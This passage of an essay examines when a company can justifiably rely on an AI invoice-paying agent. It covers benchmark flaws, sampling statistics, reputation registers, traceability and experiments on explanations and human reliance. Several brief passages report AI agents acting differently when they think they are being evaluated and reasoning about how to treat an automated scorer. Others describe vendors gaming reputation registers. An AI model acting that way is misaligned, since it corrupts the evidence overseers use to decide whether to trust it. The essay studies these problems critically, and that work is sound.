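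SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real Python projects that developers have often used to compare their models. A model changes a program's code, and automated tests check whether its solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended using a different benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

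OpenAI audited the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly could have scored as low as 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that models had learned from some of the published solutions during training, which can raise their scores. A model that has memorised the expected solution can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

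The audit concentrated on tasks that models failed, so it is better evidence of how often the tests rejected good solutions than of how often they accepted bad ones. Measuring the second rate would require examining the solutions that passed.

Clerks also miss some wrong payments and reject some correct ones. Suppose 1 per cent of the agent's payments are wrong, and clerks miss 30 per cent of the wrong payments and reject 2 per cent of the correct ones. In 1,000 payments, they will catch 7 of the 10 errors and reject about 20 correct payments. The agent's recorded error rate will be 2.7 per cent, nearly three times the true rate, and most of the recorded errors will be correct payments that the clerks rejected.

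If clerks never reject a correct payment but miss 30 per cent of the errors, a clean sample of 1,000 payments only shows that the error rate is below about 0.43 per cent, rather than 0.3 per cent. This correction works when the clerks' misses are spread evenly across types of error. But if they never recognise a forged order, no number of checks will reveal how often the agent pays on one. The company can measure how good its clerks are by having two of them check some payments separately and a senior colleague investigate any disagreements, though this won't reveal errors that both clerks miss.

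### Conduct under test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. The test results were accurate, but they were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road, and repeating the test would not have helped.

An AI agent can behave differently when it thinks it is being evaluated, even if nobody designed it to. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that broke into Hugging Face reasoned at length about how an automated scorer might treat them. An invoice agent might likewise take more care than usual if it notices that its test invoices all carry the same date, or that a clerk is approving every payment this month.

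The company can reduce this risk by waiting until the agent has made its payments before choosing which ones to check. The agent then can't treat the checked payments differently unless it can predict the choice. It may still be careful with every payment because any of them might be checked. That is good for the company as long as the checks continue, but the record wouldn't show how the agent would behave after the company announced it was ending them.

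### Shared registers of outcomes

One company may need six years to collect 30,000 checks. If 50 companies each check 20 payments a day and share the results, they will have that many in 30 days. Durante would give this job to a trusted third party. Taddeo cites Web of Trust, a service that combined users' ratings of websites so that people could judge a site before their first visit.

In 2002, Jøsang and Ismail proposed the beta reputation system, a widely used method for such registers. It scores an agent with r good reports and s bad ones as (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), the formula for the expected success rate under a uniform prior. The system can give less weight to reports from sources with poor reputations. It can also include a forgetting factor, which makes old reports count for less so that the score responds when an agent changes.

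However, a register that discounts old reports so that it can react quickly to updates can't also show that an agent is extremely reliable. If each report counts for 1 per cent less every time a new one arrives, all past reports together never weigh more than 100 new ones. An agent that has never made an error can then score at most 101/102, or 99.0 per cent, even after a million payments.

Pooling reports makes the other assumptions harder to meet, because the 50 companies may run different versions of the agent, have different suppliers and disagree about what counts as an error. To correct for these differences, a register would need to store the agent's version, the type of invoice and how each payment was checked, as well as the agent's name and score. A vendor could also fill the register with easy successes by having its agent pay thousands of simple invoices between firms the vendor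 controls.

Agents can also escape a bad record by returning under a new name, which Ramchurn and colleagues describe as a way to avoid punishment. In the beta system, an agent with no reports scores 50 per cent. An agent with 10 good and 30 bad reports scores 26 per cent, so it gains by starting again, while an agent with 98 good and 2 bad reports would drop from 97 per cent to 50 per cent.

A high threshold discourages this, though perhaps not enough. An agent with no failures needs 32 successes to reach a score of 97 per cent. An agent that gets a tenth of its payments wrong has about a 3 per cent chance of making its first 32 correctly, so a vendor that launched 30 copies of it under different names could expect about one to pass. The company would be safer if it required a minimum number of results as well as a high score, and if the register linked each agent to the firm behind it.

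Strict rules also disadvantage honest newcomers, which have no record yet. In Taddeo's model, two such agents first deal with each other without trust, like Robinson Crusoe and Friday, and develop it only if the results are good.

### When experience teaches

Clerks who work with the agent every day will form an opinion of it without any formula. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein studied the skilled intuition of experts such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for relying on intuitive opinions like the clerks'. The environment has to be regular enough for people to predict outcomes from what they can observe, and people need enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those regularities. Someone who picks shares can practise for decades without becoming skilled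 if prices are too unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that people's confidence in their intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

A clerk who checks 20 payments a day and finds out by the next morning which were wrong is well placed to learn which invoices the agent misreads. If she says it has trouble with handwritten ones, the company should probably listen, even before it has enough cases for a calculation. But if the vendor updates the agent every month, what she has learned may soon be out of date.

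She learns much less about fraud from experience. Forged orders are rare, and the company may discover one only months later or never, so 20 years in the accounts department could leave her with only a handful of cases to learn from. The company can provide some of the missing experience by entering a few forged orders itself, along with invoices that match them, blocking the payments at the bank, and telling her the next day which of these invoices the agent tried to pay.

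## Whether a reliable agent must also be traceable

If clerks have checked 30,000 of the invoice agent's payments and found no errors, the company could reasonably ask why it should also store traces. The case against the traceability condition runs roughly like this:

1. A company can justifiably rely on an agent if it has good evidence that the agent will do its task properly.
2. A long record of well-checked results is good evidence of this.
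3. People can collect such a record without knowing how the agent reaches its decisions.
4. So a company can justifiably rely on an agent that nobody can trace.

The first premise is close to the definition of justified reliance, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show either that results are not enough or that people can't interpret them without knowing something about the process.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

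The philosopher Alex John London defended the use of unexplained but reliable systems in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Aristotle noticed that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people with only a theory. Someone who knows that chicken is healthy will feed a patient better than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not that chicken is lean.

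Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical knowledge is much less complete, so a convincing explanation may be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more lung cancer and died more often than the control group.

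London adds that demanding explanations can do harm. If an unreadable model misses 5 of every 100 tumours and a readable one misses 8, a hospital that insists on the readable model will miss 3 more tumours in every 100. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return.

These examples are good evidence that people can rely on a treatment without an explanation of its mechanism, but much weaker evidence that they can do without records. If a manufacturer contaminates a batch of lithium tablets, pharmacists can withdraw that batch because they know its number, even though nobody can fully explain how lithium works. London also wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on, and hospitals to keep auditing its accuracy. Regulators and hospitals can't do this unless they know which system is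 running and on which cases.

A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows how a good record can mislead. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that the model, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could see and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that hospitals shouldn't use it to decide who needs intensive care without testing it for that purpose.

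That is sound advice, but a hospital that saw only the network's accuracy might not realise that these were different questions. If it started sending low-risk patients home, asthma patients would lose the care that had made their low scores accurate. A trial would reveal the problem only after some patients had gone without it. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the score might have asked about it first.

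### Epistemic opacity and computational reliabilism

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that matters for judging its result. An agent that follows 50 written rules is opaque to a clerk until she reads them. A process is essentially opaque to someone if they could never know all its relevant elements, given the kind of being they are. A calculation with a trillion steps is essentially opaque to every human, even if a log contains all the steps, because nobody lives long enough to read them.

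*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) divides the problem into access and surveyability. To follow a computation like a proof, a person needs access to every step and the ability to check them all in a finite time. A complete trace can provide access without making the steps surveyable. Humphreys concluded in 2004, in a passage quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, that computational science had to stop insisting on transparency, because otherwise scientists would have to reject the results of most simulations.

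Durán and Formanek avoid this with an adapted form of reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It says:

If S's belief that p results from process m, and m is reliable, then S is justified in believing p.

A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which will probably make a good cup tomorrow if it makes one today, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another good one. In computational reliabilism, the process is a computer simulation and the belief is a claim about its results, though Durán and Formanek think much of their account extends to other uses of computers.

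Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter. Researchers needn't check every step of a simulation, but they do need reasons to think it reliable, and reasons to think that their ways of testing it are sound. They name four sources of such reasons, which would look like this for the invoice agent:

| Source of reliability | What it involves | Example for the invoice agent |
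|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program correctly implements its model, and that its results match the world | Engineers test the one per cent limit; clerks compare payments with the goods that arrived |
| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether several different models give the same result | The company runs three agents built on different language models |
| History of successes and failures | Looking at how earlier uses turned out | Clerks keep a track record |
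| Expert knowledge | Asking people who know the field | A senior accountant reviews the agent's rules |

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger support for reliability than expert opinion, which can be idiosyncratic, but they don't try to measure how much support each source gives. They admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. For a company, it probably ends with records that nobody seriously doubts, such as the bank's.

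Durán has since extended computational reliabilism to algorithms more generally, as an alternative to justifying their results through transparency. He and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. According to *Transparent AI* (2021), a commentary on their article, they regard transparency as necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient. Computational reliabilism doesn't itself imply that transparency is necessary.

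The four sources still depend on some records, such as the agent's specification and version number. Reliabilism also supports predictions only about situations similar to past ones, so people need a way to tell whether the next situation is similar.

### Two agents with the same record

Suppose a company tests two invoice agents on the same 10,000 invoices, and each gets 20 wrong. Both use a tool that reads one part of the page, and their traces record which part. Agent A finds the words "Total due" and reads the number beside them. Agent B always reads the number in the bottom right corner. The company's largest supplier, which sends 120 of the 400 invoices the company receives each day, announces that its invoices will have a customer number in that corner from 1 November.

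Until 1 November, each agent will make about one error a day. From then on, agent B will misread all 120 of the supplier's invoices, raising its error rate from 0.2 per cent to about 30 per cent. The results so far provide the same evidence about both agents, but someone who has read the traces has good reason to keep using agent A and to stop giving agent B that supplier's invoices.

A reliabilist could reply that agent B isn't reliable under November's conditions, and that a robustness test would have shown this. Testers could move the total on copies of old invoices without reading any trace. But they could also change the font, the language, the currency or the order of the lines, and they may not have time to try everything. The trace would help them choose what to try and judge whether November resembles October in the ways that affect agent B. A new logo in the top left corner doesn't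 affect it, but moving the total by a few centimetres affects it greatly.

The trace is useful here only because agent B's habit appears in a tool call. If a language model had looked at the whole page and reported the amount, the trace would have contained 9,980 correct answers and no sign of how the model found them. The company might then have learned more from moving the total on the page than from using an attribution method, because attribution methods are poor at predicting what happens when an input changes.

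Conditions can also change because someone wants the agent to fail. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a small, colourful patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. Anyone can print it and put it in front of a camera, and the classifiers will tend to label the scene a toaster whatever else is there. A classifier's good record on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness. A fraudster might find a mark that makes the invoice agent pay. Traces of honest invoices probably wouldn't reveal that weakness either, so to find it, the company would need people to attack the agent on purpose. After a real attack, though, the company could search the traces for other invoices with the same mark.

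### An agent whose results nobody checks

Suppose a company has traces but no feedback. Its agent has made 100,000 payments in a year, and an outside witness protects a complete record of every run. Nobody has compared the payments with deliveries, asked suppliers about them or read the traces. The company can find out exactly what the agent did with any invoice, but it doesn't know how often the agent was right.

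Reading the traces would reveal some errors, though not payments on forged orders. Logging everything is not enough reason for a manager to rely on the agent, because the traces are only potential evidence until someone reads them.

This company is still much better off than one with no records. It can choose 1,000 payments at random, retrieve the invoices and orders from the traces, and compare them with delivery notes. At six minutes each, this would take one clerk 100 hours. If she finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 0.3 per cent. She may not be able to settle every case, because nobody may remember whether a plumber came last March. The company would have done better to check a few payments each week.

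### A reliable agent whose logs are lost

Suppose clerks at another company have checked 30,000 of its agent's payments over six years without finding an error. A server failure then destroys every trace, but the clerks' results survive, along with a record of which version of the agent they checked. The agent is as reliable as it was before the failure, and the company still has its evidence of this, so it would be odd to say that losing the traces made its reliance on the agent unjustified.

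This case supports London and the reliabilists. If the agent, its work and its environment stay the same, the company doesn't need traces of past payments to justify relying on the agent for the next payment.

Without the traces, nobody can show which order the agent consulted if a supplier disputes a payment from last year. If clerks find an error next week, they can correct that payment but can't search six years of traces for others with the same fault. And if the version number had been stored only in the traces, nobody could be sure that the agent with the good record was still the one running, which would weaken the justification for relying on it.

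If logging resumes, the company will soon be able to investigate new errors again. Otherwise, each update and each new type of supplier will make it harder to tell whether the old results still apply, and the company would need many more checks to remain justified in relying on the agent. Traceability therefore seems less important for justifying reliance at a single moment than for keeping it justified as things change.

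### Acting on someone's behalf

von Eschenbach argues that trust requires more than reliability. A person should trust someone with a task only if they have good reason to believe that the other is competent and will act on their behalf. Suppose an investor who cares about climate change learns that her broker has earned a good return by buying shares in fossil fuel companies. She could feel betrayed even though the broker made her money. On this view, people need some insight into how and why a system acts, so an opaque system can be reliable without being something they should trust. Durán and a co-author survey the wider dispute over whether trust in AI needs such an "extra factor".

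This argument concerns trust in a demanding sense, so a reliabilist could accept it and say that companies need only justified reliance. The client would also see the broker's conduct in the results if they looked at the list of shares as well as the return. Likewise, a company can count paying a large supplier before a small one as an error and check how often it happens.

One of von Eschenbach's own examples fits this reply. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It compared the program's errors by race and reported in 2016 that the program wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white ones. But such comparisons need enough cases. If a company has only three suppliers from a particular country, counting held invoices probably won't reveal that the agent is treating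 them unfairly.

Von Eschenbach also does not expect every user to understand the system. A patient can trust a doctor, who trusts a technician, who can obtain an explanation. Only one person in the chain needs access to the reasons, so the condition is easier to meet than it first seems.

### Responsibility for opaque tools

Koskinen points out that scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them to be honest and careful. This trust extends to instruments. A biologist can use a microscope she doesn't understand because she trusts its builders, who do understand it. Koskinen worries that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for what an essentially opaque AI system does, because even its developers don't fully understand it. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but objects that they don't distinguish trust from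 reliance or discuss responsibility at all.

How serious this is depends on how much someone has to understand before they can take responsibility. Doctors take responsibility for prescribing lithium without fully understanding how it works. Similarly, a manager who knows how the invoice agent was tested, where it tends to fail and how to stop it could plausibly answer for its payments. But Koskinen is right that we can't tell from a success rate who should have prevented a particular failure.

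Invoice payments are also easier to justify independently than the results of many scientific uses of AI. Koskinen agrees that opacity is harmless if scientists use a system only to suggest hypotheses and then establish them in some other way. Similarly, an invoice, a genuine order and a signed delivery note justify a payment however the agent came to make it. Someone must still keep those documents and link them to the payment, so the company needs a modest form of traceability.

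### What a refused supplier can ask for

Suppose the agent wrongly puts only one invoice in 10,000 on hold. A supplier whose invoice is on hold can't learn from this figure what is wrong or how to put it right. A lower error rate wouldn't help, because the supplier is asking about one particular invoice. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that people can't appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. They add that transparency may be valuable in itself, as a "right to know". Some laws already require reasons for certain decisions.

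The company doesn't always need the agent's trace to answer a supplier whose invoice was held. A clerk could recheck the invoice and either give the supplier a good reason for the hold, such as a price five per cent above the order, or release the payment. But her reason might not be the one that caused the hold. If the agent held the invoice because of the supplier's country, her explanation would hide this, and the company would need a trace or a test to discover it.

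The duty to give reasons rests on fairness rather than evidence, and it is stronger when the refusal does more harm. A short message is enough when payment for printer paper is delayed by a week, but someone refused a mortgage is owed a fuller explanation.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues agree that people should have some right to an explanation, but think critics often demand more from machines than from people. Human decisions rest partly on hunches and first impressions. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later give a respectable reason, unaware that it wasn't the real one. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to use AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, and accepted that this might delay the use of deep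 neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that human decision-makers could meet this standard.

Zerilli and colleagues prefer explanations of the kind people give one another. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physical make-up, by design, and by beliefs and aims. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, a description of her neurons would only make her decision harder to understand. They think an algorithm's decisions should also be explained by beliefs and aims.

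Another research team, quoted in The Psychologist, warns against holding algorithms to higher standards than less accurate people "that we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine replies that this warning holds only if the algorithm is more accurate, which needs clear evidence.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. In the language of beliefs and aims, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to lower the nose. That description leaves out the fact engineers most need to know, that one faulty sensor could cause a disaster.

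Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can usually inspect and change a program's design more easily than a brain. Because people choose the design, they have more responsibility for it. Software should therefore meet a higher standard of transparency by default, though a large enough benefit could justify an opaque system. They also mention that people have a right to privacy that machines lack, but don't develop the point.

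The claim that software is easier to inspect is truer of the 737 Max than of a language model, whose billions of parameters are about as unreadable as a brain. But much of an agent's design lies outside the model. Engineers can see which tools the agent uses, which data it depends on and how much it may spend. Faults like the one in the 737 Max can also occur in these parts of the design.

Requiring the invoice agent to leave a trace is mostly not a double standard, because companies already expect clerks to keep invoices, sign approvals and note which order they used. Auditors don't ask how a clerk's brain produced a payment decision, so requiring a full account of the model's internal workings would be a higher standard, and probably an unreasonable one for routine invoices.

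A related article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, argues that public authorities should keep explaining their decisions to the standard already applied to human decision-makers. The authority would then remain fully responsible however it reached the decision, and citizens could question it in ordinary language.

One good reason to be somewhat stricter with agents than with human clerks is that a faulty update can introduce the same mistake everywhere an agent is used, while clerks at different companies will seldom start making the same mistake on the same day. If 50 companies use the same agent and each receives 400 invoices a day, the update can affect 20,000 invoices before the next morning.

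### How much reliance each case permits

In the three imagined companies, feedback alone seems to support more reliance on an agent than traces alone when the work is familiar and errors soon come to light. Traces are more useful when the work is new, because clerks can examine the agent's process before many results exist. They also help when results are hard to see, because clerks can check the traces against independent records.

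The stakes matter even if the evidence stays the same. If an agent makes 400 payments a day and its error rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, the company should allow for 1.2 wrong payments a day. If the company loses the full amount of each wrong payment, that costs 24 euros a day when each payment is 20 euros, and 24,000 euros a day when each is 20,000 euros.

In the table below, feedback means regular checks on a random sample of payments and holds. The entries are judgements about what would be reasonable for an accounts department, and a company with less to lose could set looser requirements.

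| Evidence available | Familiar work, small payments, errors soon visible | New kinds of invoice | Very large payments | Errors that may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and feedback | Agent pays alone; clerks check a sample | After a trial, agent pays small amounts alone; clerks read traces and check more results | Agent prepares the payment; a person approves it, using the trace | Agent pays small amounts alone; clerks compare traces with outside records and plant test cases |
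| Feedback, no trace | Agent pays alone; clerks check a sample, and a larger one after updates | A clerk approves each payment until there are enough results | A person approves each payment after collecting the documents separately | A clerk approves each payment, since good results are weak evidence here |
| Trace, no feedback | Agent pays small amounts alone only while clerks check a sample of past payments | A clerk approves each payment, using the trace | A person approves each payment and checks the order and delivery independently | A clerk approves each payment and compares the trace with outside records |
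| Neither | Agent pays alone only if someone else covers the losses, such as a vendor that refunds errors | No reliance; the agent may only make suggestions | No reliance | No reliance |

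## What people do with explanations and feedback

A company can work out how far its evidence justifies relying on an agent, but its clerks may still rely on the agent more or less than that. Researchers have tested how explanations and feedback affect people's stated trust, their actual reliance, and how often the person and the system together get the right result.

These measurements can conflict. In one study, pilots received false automated alerts to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Similarly, a clerk might rely more on the invoice agent after a software update and make worse decisions as a result.

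### Forecasts of second dates

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful experiments for comparing explanations with feedback, because they varied both. The two preregistered experiments had the same design, with 800 participants in one and 711 in the other. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including their ages, how they had rated each other and how similar their interests were. They then estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date.

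They did this for twelve couples, the first two as practice. Then they went through the same couples again with a forecast from an AI model and could revise their estimates. The model was correct for about 79 per cent of couples it hadn't seen in training, which was better than most people managed.

Each participant was in one of six groups. Two groups got no explanation of the AI's forecasts, two got a chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall, and two got a chart of the factors that mattered for the couple in question. One group in each pair also learned, after every revised estimate, whether the couple had matched.

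Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the AI's forecast that a person moves:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's forecast)

Suppose someone first puts the chance of a second date at 40 per cent and the AI puts it at 80:

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
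| 40% | 0 | Ignored the AI |
| 60% | 0.5 | Went halfway |
| 80% | 1 | Adopted the AI's forecast |
| 90% | 1.25 | Overshot it |
| 30% | −0.25 | Contradicted it |

When the first estimate is close to the AI's, a small revision produces a very large weight, so the researchers excluded cases where the gap was under 15 percentage points. They had planned a cut-off of 5 points, but the main result was the same with either.

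Feedback raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had no robust effect. The overall chart raised reliance in the first experiment, but the increase was only just statistically significant, depended on the cut-off, and did not recur in the second experiment. Whether people got feedback and explanations together or separately made no difference.

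Explanations may raise reliance slightly. Every estimate of their effect was positive, between a third and a half the size of the effect of feedback, so the results do not show that explanations have no effect. The experiments did not measure stated trust. Participants reported only whether the AI system was easy to understand, and on average they found it fairly easy in every group.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that people judge one another by their intentions and machines by their results. A simpler reason may be that the charts didn't contain the information people needed. A chart showing that attractiveness mattered more than shared interests doesn't reveal how often the model is right, and few people have firm views about how much attractiveness ought to count. An accountant has firm views about how to check an invoice, so an explanation might affect her more. Earlier work by Wang and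 Yin, which Ahn and colleagues cite, points this way. Wang and Yin tested four types of explanation, and none helped people decide when to rely on the AI in fields they knew little about, but two helped modestly in fields they knew better.

### Why more reliance barely improved accuracy

The AI forecast better than most participants, so one would expect people who relied on it more to make more accurate estimates. Feedback reduced the average gap between people's final estimates and the outcomes in the first experiment, but not significantly in the second. Explanations made no detectable difference in either.

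Part of the reason is that people who got feedback more often overshot the AI's forecast (in 21.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8.5 per cent without feedback) or contradicted it (6.6 per cent, compared with 3.2). They made more very good forecasts and more very bad ones, which largely cancelled out.

Overshooting also explains why the result depends on how one measures error. Suppose a couple has a 70 per cent chance of a second date. Someone who estimates 70 per cent will be off by 0.3 if there is a second date and by 0.7 if there isn't, for an average error of 0.42. Someone who overshoots to 100 per cent will be off by 0 or 1, for an average error of 0.30. Squaring the errors before averaging them reverses the order, giving 0.21 for the accurate estimate and 0.30 for the extreme one.

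Ahn and colleagues mainly measured unsquared error, and by that measure people gained from moving moderately past the AI's forecast. The benefit of the AI's advice shrank only when people moved more than twice the distance from their initial forecast to the AI's. But the researchers paid participants according to squared error, and feedback had practically no effect on squared error across the two experiments. So there is good evidence that feedback made people rely more on the AI, but hardly any that it improved their forecasts.

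The contradictions seem to have a different cause. When people moved towards the AI's forecast and then learned that their own first estimate had been better, they relied on the AI less for the next couple, and their error on that couple tended to be larger. Reliance didn't drop in this way among people without feedback, who couldn't know that following the AI had made their estimate worse. A model that is right 79 per cent of the time gets about two couples in ten wrong, so one failure is no reason to abandon it. These analyses were exploratory, and ten couples are too few to show whether this reaction would have faded with practice.

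### Explanations and the AI's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on whether explanations help people recognize when a model is wrong. A total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. The formula used either two features of an apartment or eight.

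People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. This was true even in the first experiment, where they said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

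When a model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see its formula, including the price of a bathroom, corrected it less than people who couldn't. This was surprising because seeing the bathroom price might have helped them notice the problem.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd apartment. Two later experiments support this. Seeing the formula no longer did any harm when participants had to estimate every price themselves before they saw the model, or when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. A company could apply both ideas to payments that need approval by showing the clerk the invoice before the agent's decision and pointing out anything unusual about the invoice. The clerk could still open the trace with one click.

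Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations changed people's reliance on the AI. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. In earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, the AI had usually been far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone.

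For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when the AI gave its answer and its confidence. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they reached 88 per cent, which is no real difference. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly balanced. For book reviews, which were a partial exception, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

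These participants learned the correct answer after every question. The experiment therefore shows what explanations add for people who already have feedback and a confidence score, but not what they would add for people who have neither.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Explanations didn't make people more accurate overall in either set. The results differ on whether explanations raise reliance in ordinary cases, but the explanations were also very different. A formula for apartment prices describes the whole model without giving evidence for any particular price, whereas highlighted words in a review are evidence for one answer. People who read only the evidence for an answer tend to agree with it. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases,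 as they should, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly.

The results of these experiments are easier to compare side by side:

| Experiments | What researchers added | Stated trust | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Feedback | Not measured | Rose | Rose slightly at best |
| Ahn and colleagues | Charts of important factors | Not measured | No robust change | No detectable change |
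| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The model's formula | Rose slightly in one experiment | No change for ordinary apartments; people corrected big mistakes less in three experiments of four | No gain; worse for an unusual apartment |
| Bansal and colleagues | Highlighted words or short arguments | Not measured, though people found the AI about equally useful | Rose, whether the AI was right or wrong | No significant change |

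### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute many of these disappointing results to the effort of checking. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, and will weigh the effort each option takes against its benefit. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, people will skip it and accept the answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easier, or if being right matters enough to justify the effort.

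Suppose 2 per cent of the accounts department's payments are wrong and each wrong payment costs 50 euros. A check that always finds the error then saves one euro on average. If a clerk's time costs 30 euros an hour and a check takes six minutes, each check costs 3 euros, more than it saves. If the agent links its decision to the exact line in the order, the check might take one minute and cost 50 cents, less than it saves. A long account of the agent's reasoning would slow the check and could make it cost more than it saves.

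The clerk may weigh checking differently, because she doesn't lose 50 euros when a payment is wrong but does fall behind if she checks everything. Some research has found that holding people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions makes them less likely to follow automated advice blindly. That would fit this account, since the person who could prevent a mistake then has more to lose from it.

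This account also suggests why a trace could succeed where a chart of important factors fails. A clerk can check an order number in a trace against the invoice in seconds, but has no similarly quick way to check a claim that "shared interests" contributed 12 per cent to a forecast. This still needs testing on real traces, because most of a trace is harmless detail that could hide the one wrong number.

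### What hundreds of experiments add up to

The result of a single experiment may depend on its task or design, so it helps to look at many together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

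When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination usually beat both. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. People who are poor at a task may also be poor at noticing when to overrule the AI.

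That research mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). More capable models therefore don't seem to have made people better at combining their judgement with a machine's.

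In the newer experiments, unlike the earlier ones, people gained more from the AI when it gave explanations. This could mean that written explanations from language models are more useful than highlighted words, but explanations may also just make people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a person is right 70 per cent of the time, and explanations raise the share of answers she accepts from 60 to 80 per cent, regardless of which are right. Her accuracy rises from 82 to 86 per cent. If the AI were right only 60 per cent of the time, the same explanations would lower her accuracy from 64 to 62 per cent. So explanations that only make people more agreeable can still increase the gain over people working alone, as long as the AI is more accurate than the person, as it often was in the decision tasks.

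Vaccaro and colleagues stress that the link with explanations is exploratory and doesn't establish a cause. AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the figures for the 2026 analysis, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. In the same analysis, results were better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is also only a correlation, but it supports giving the invoice agent the routine matching and a clerk the disputed cases, rather than having both decide every invoice.

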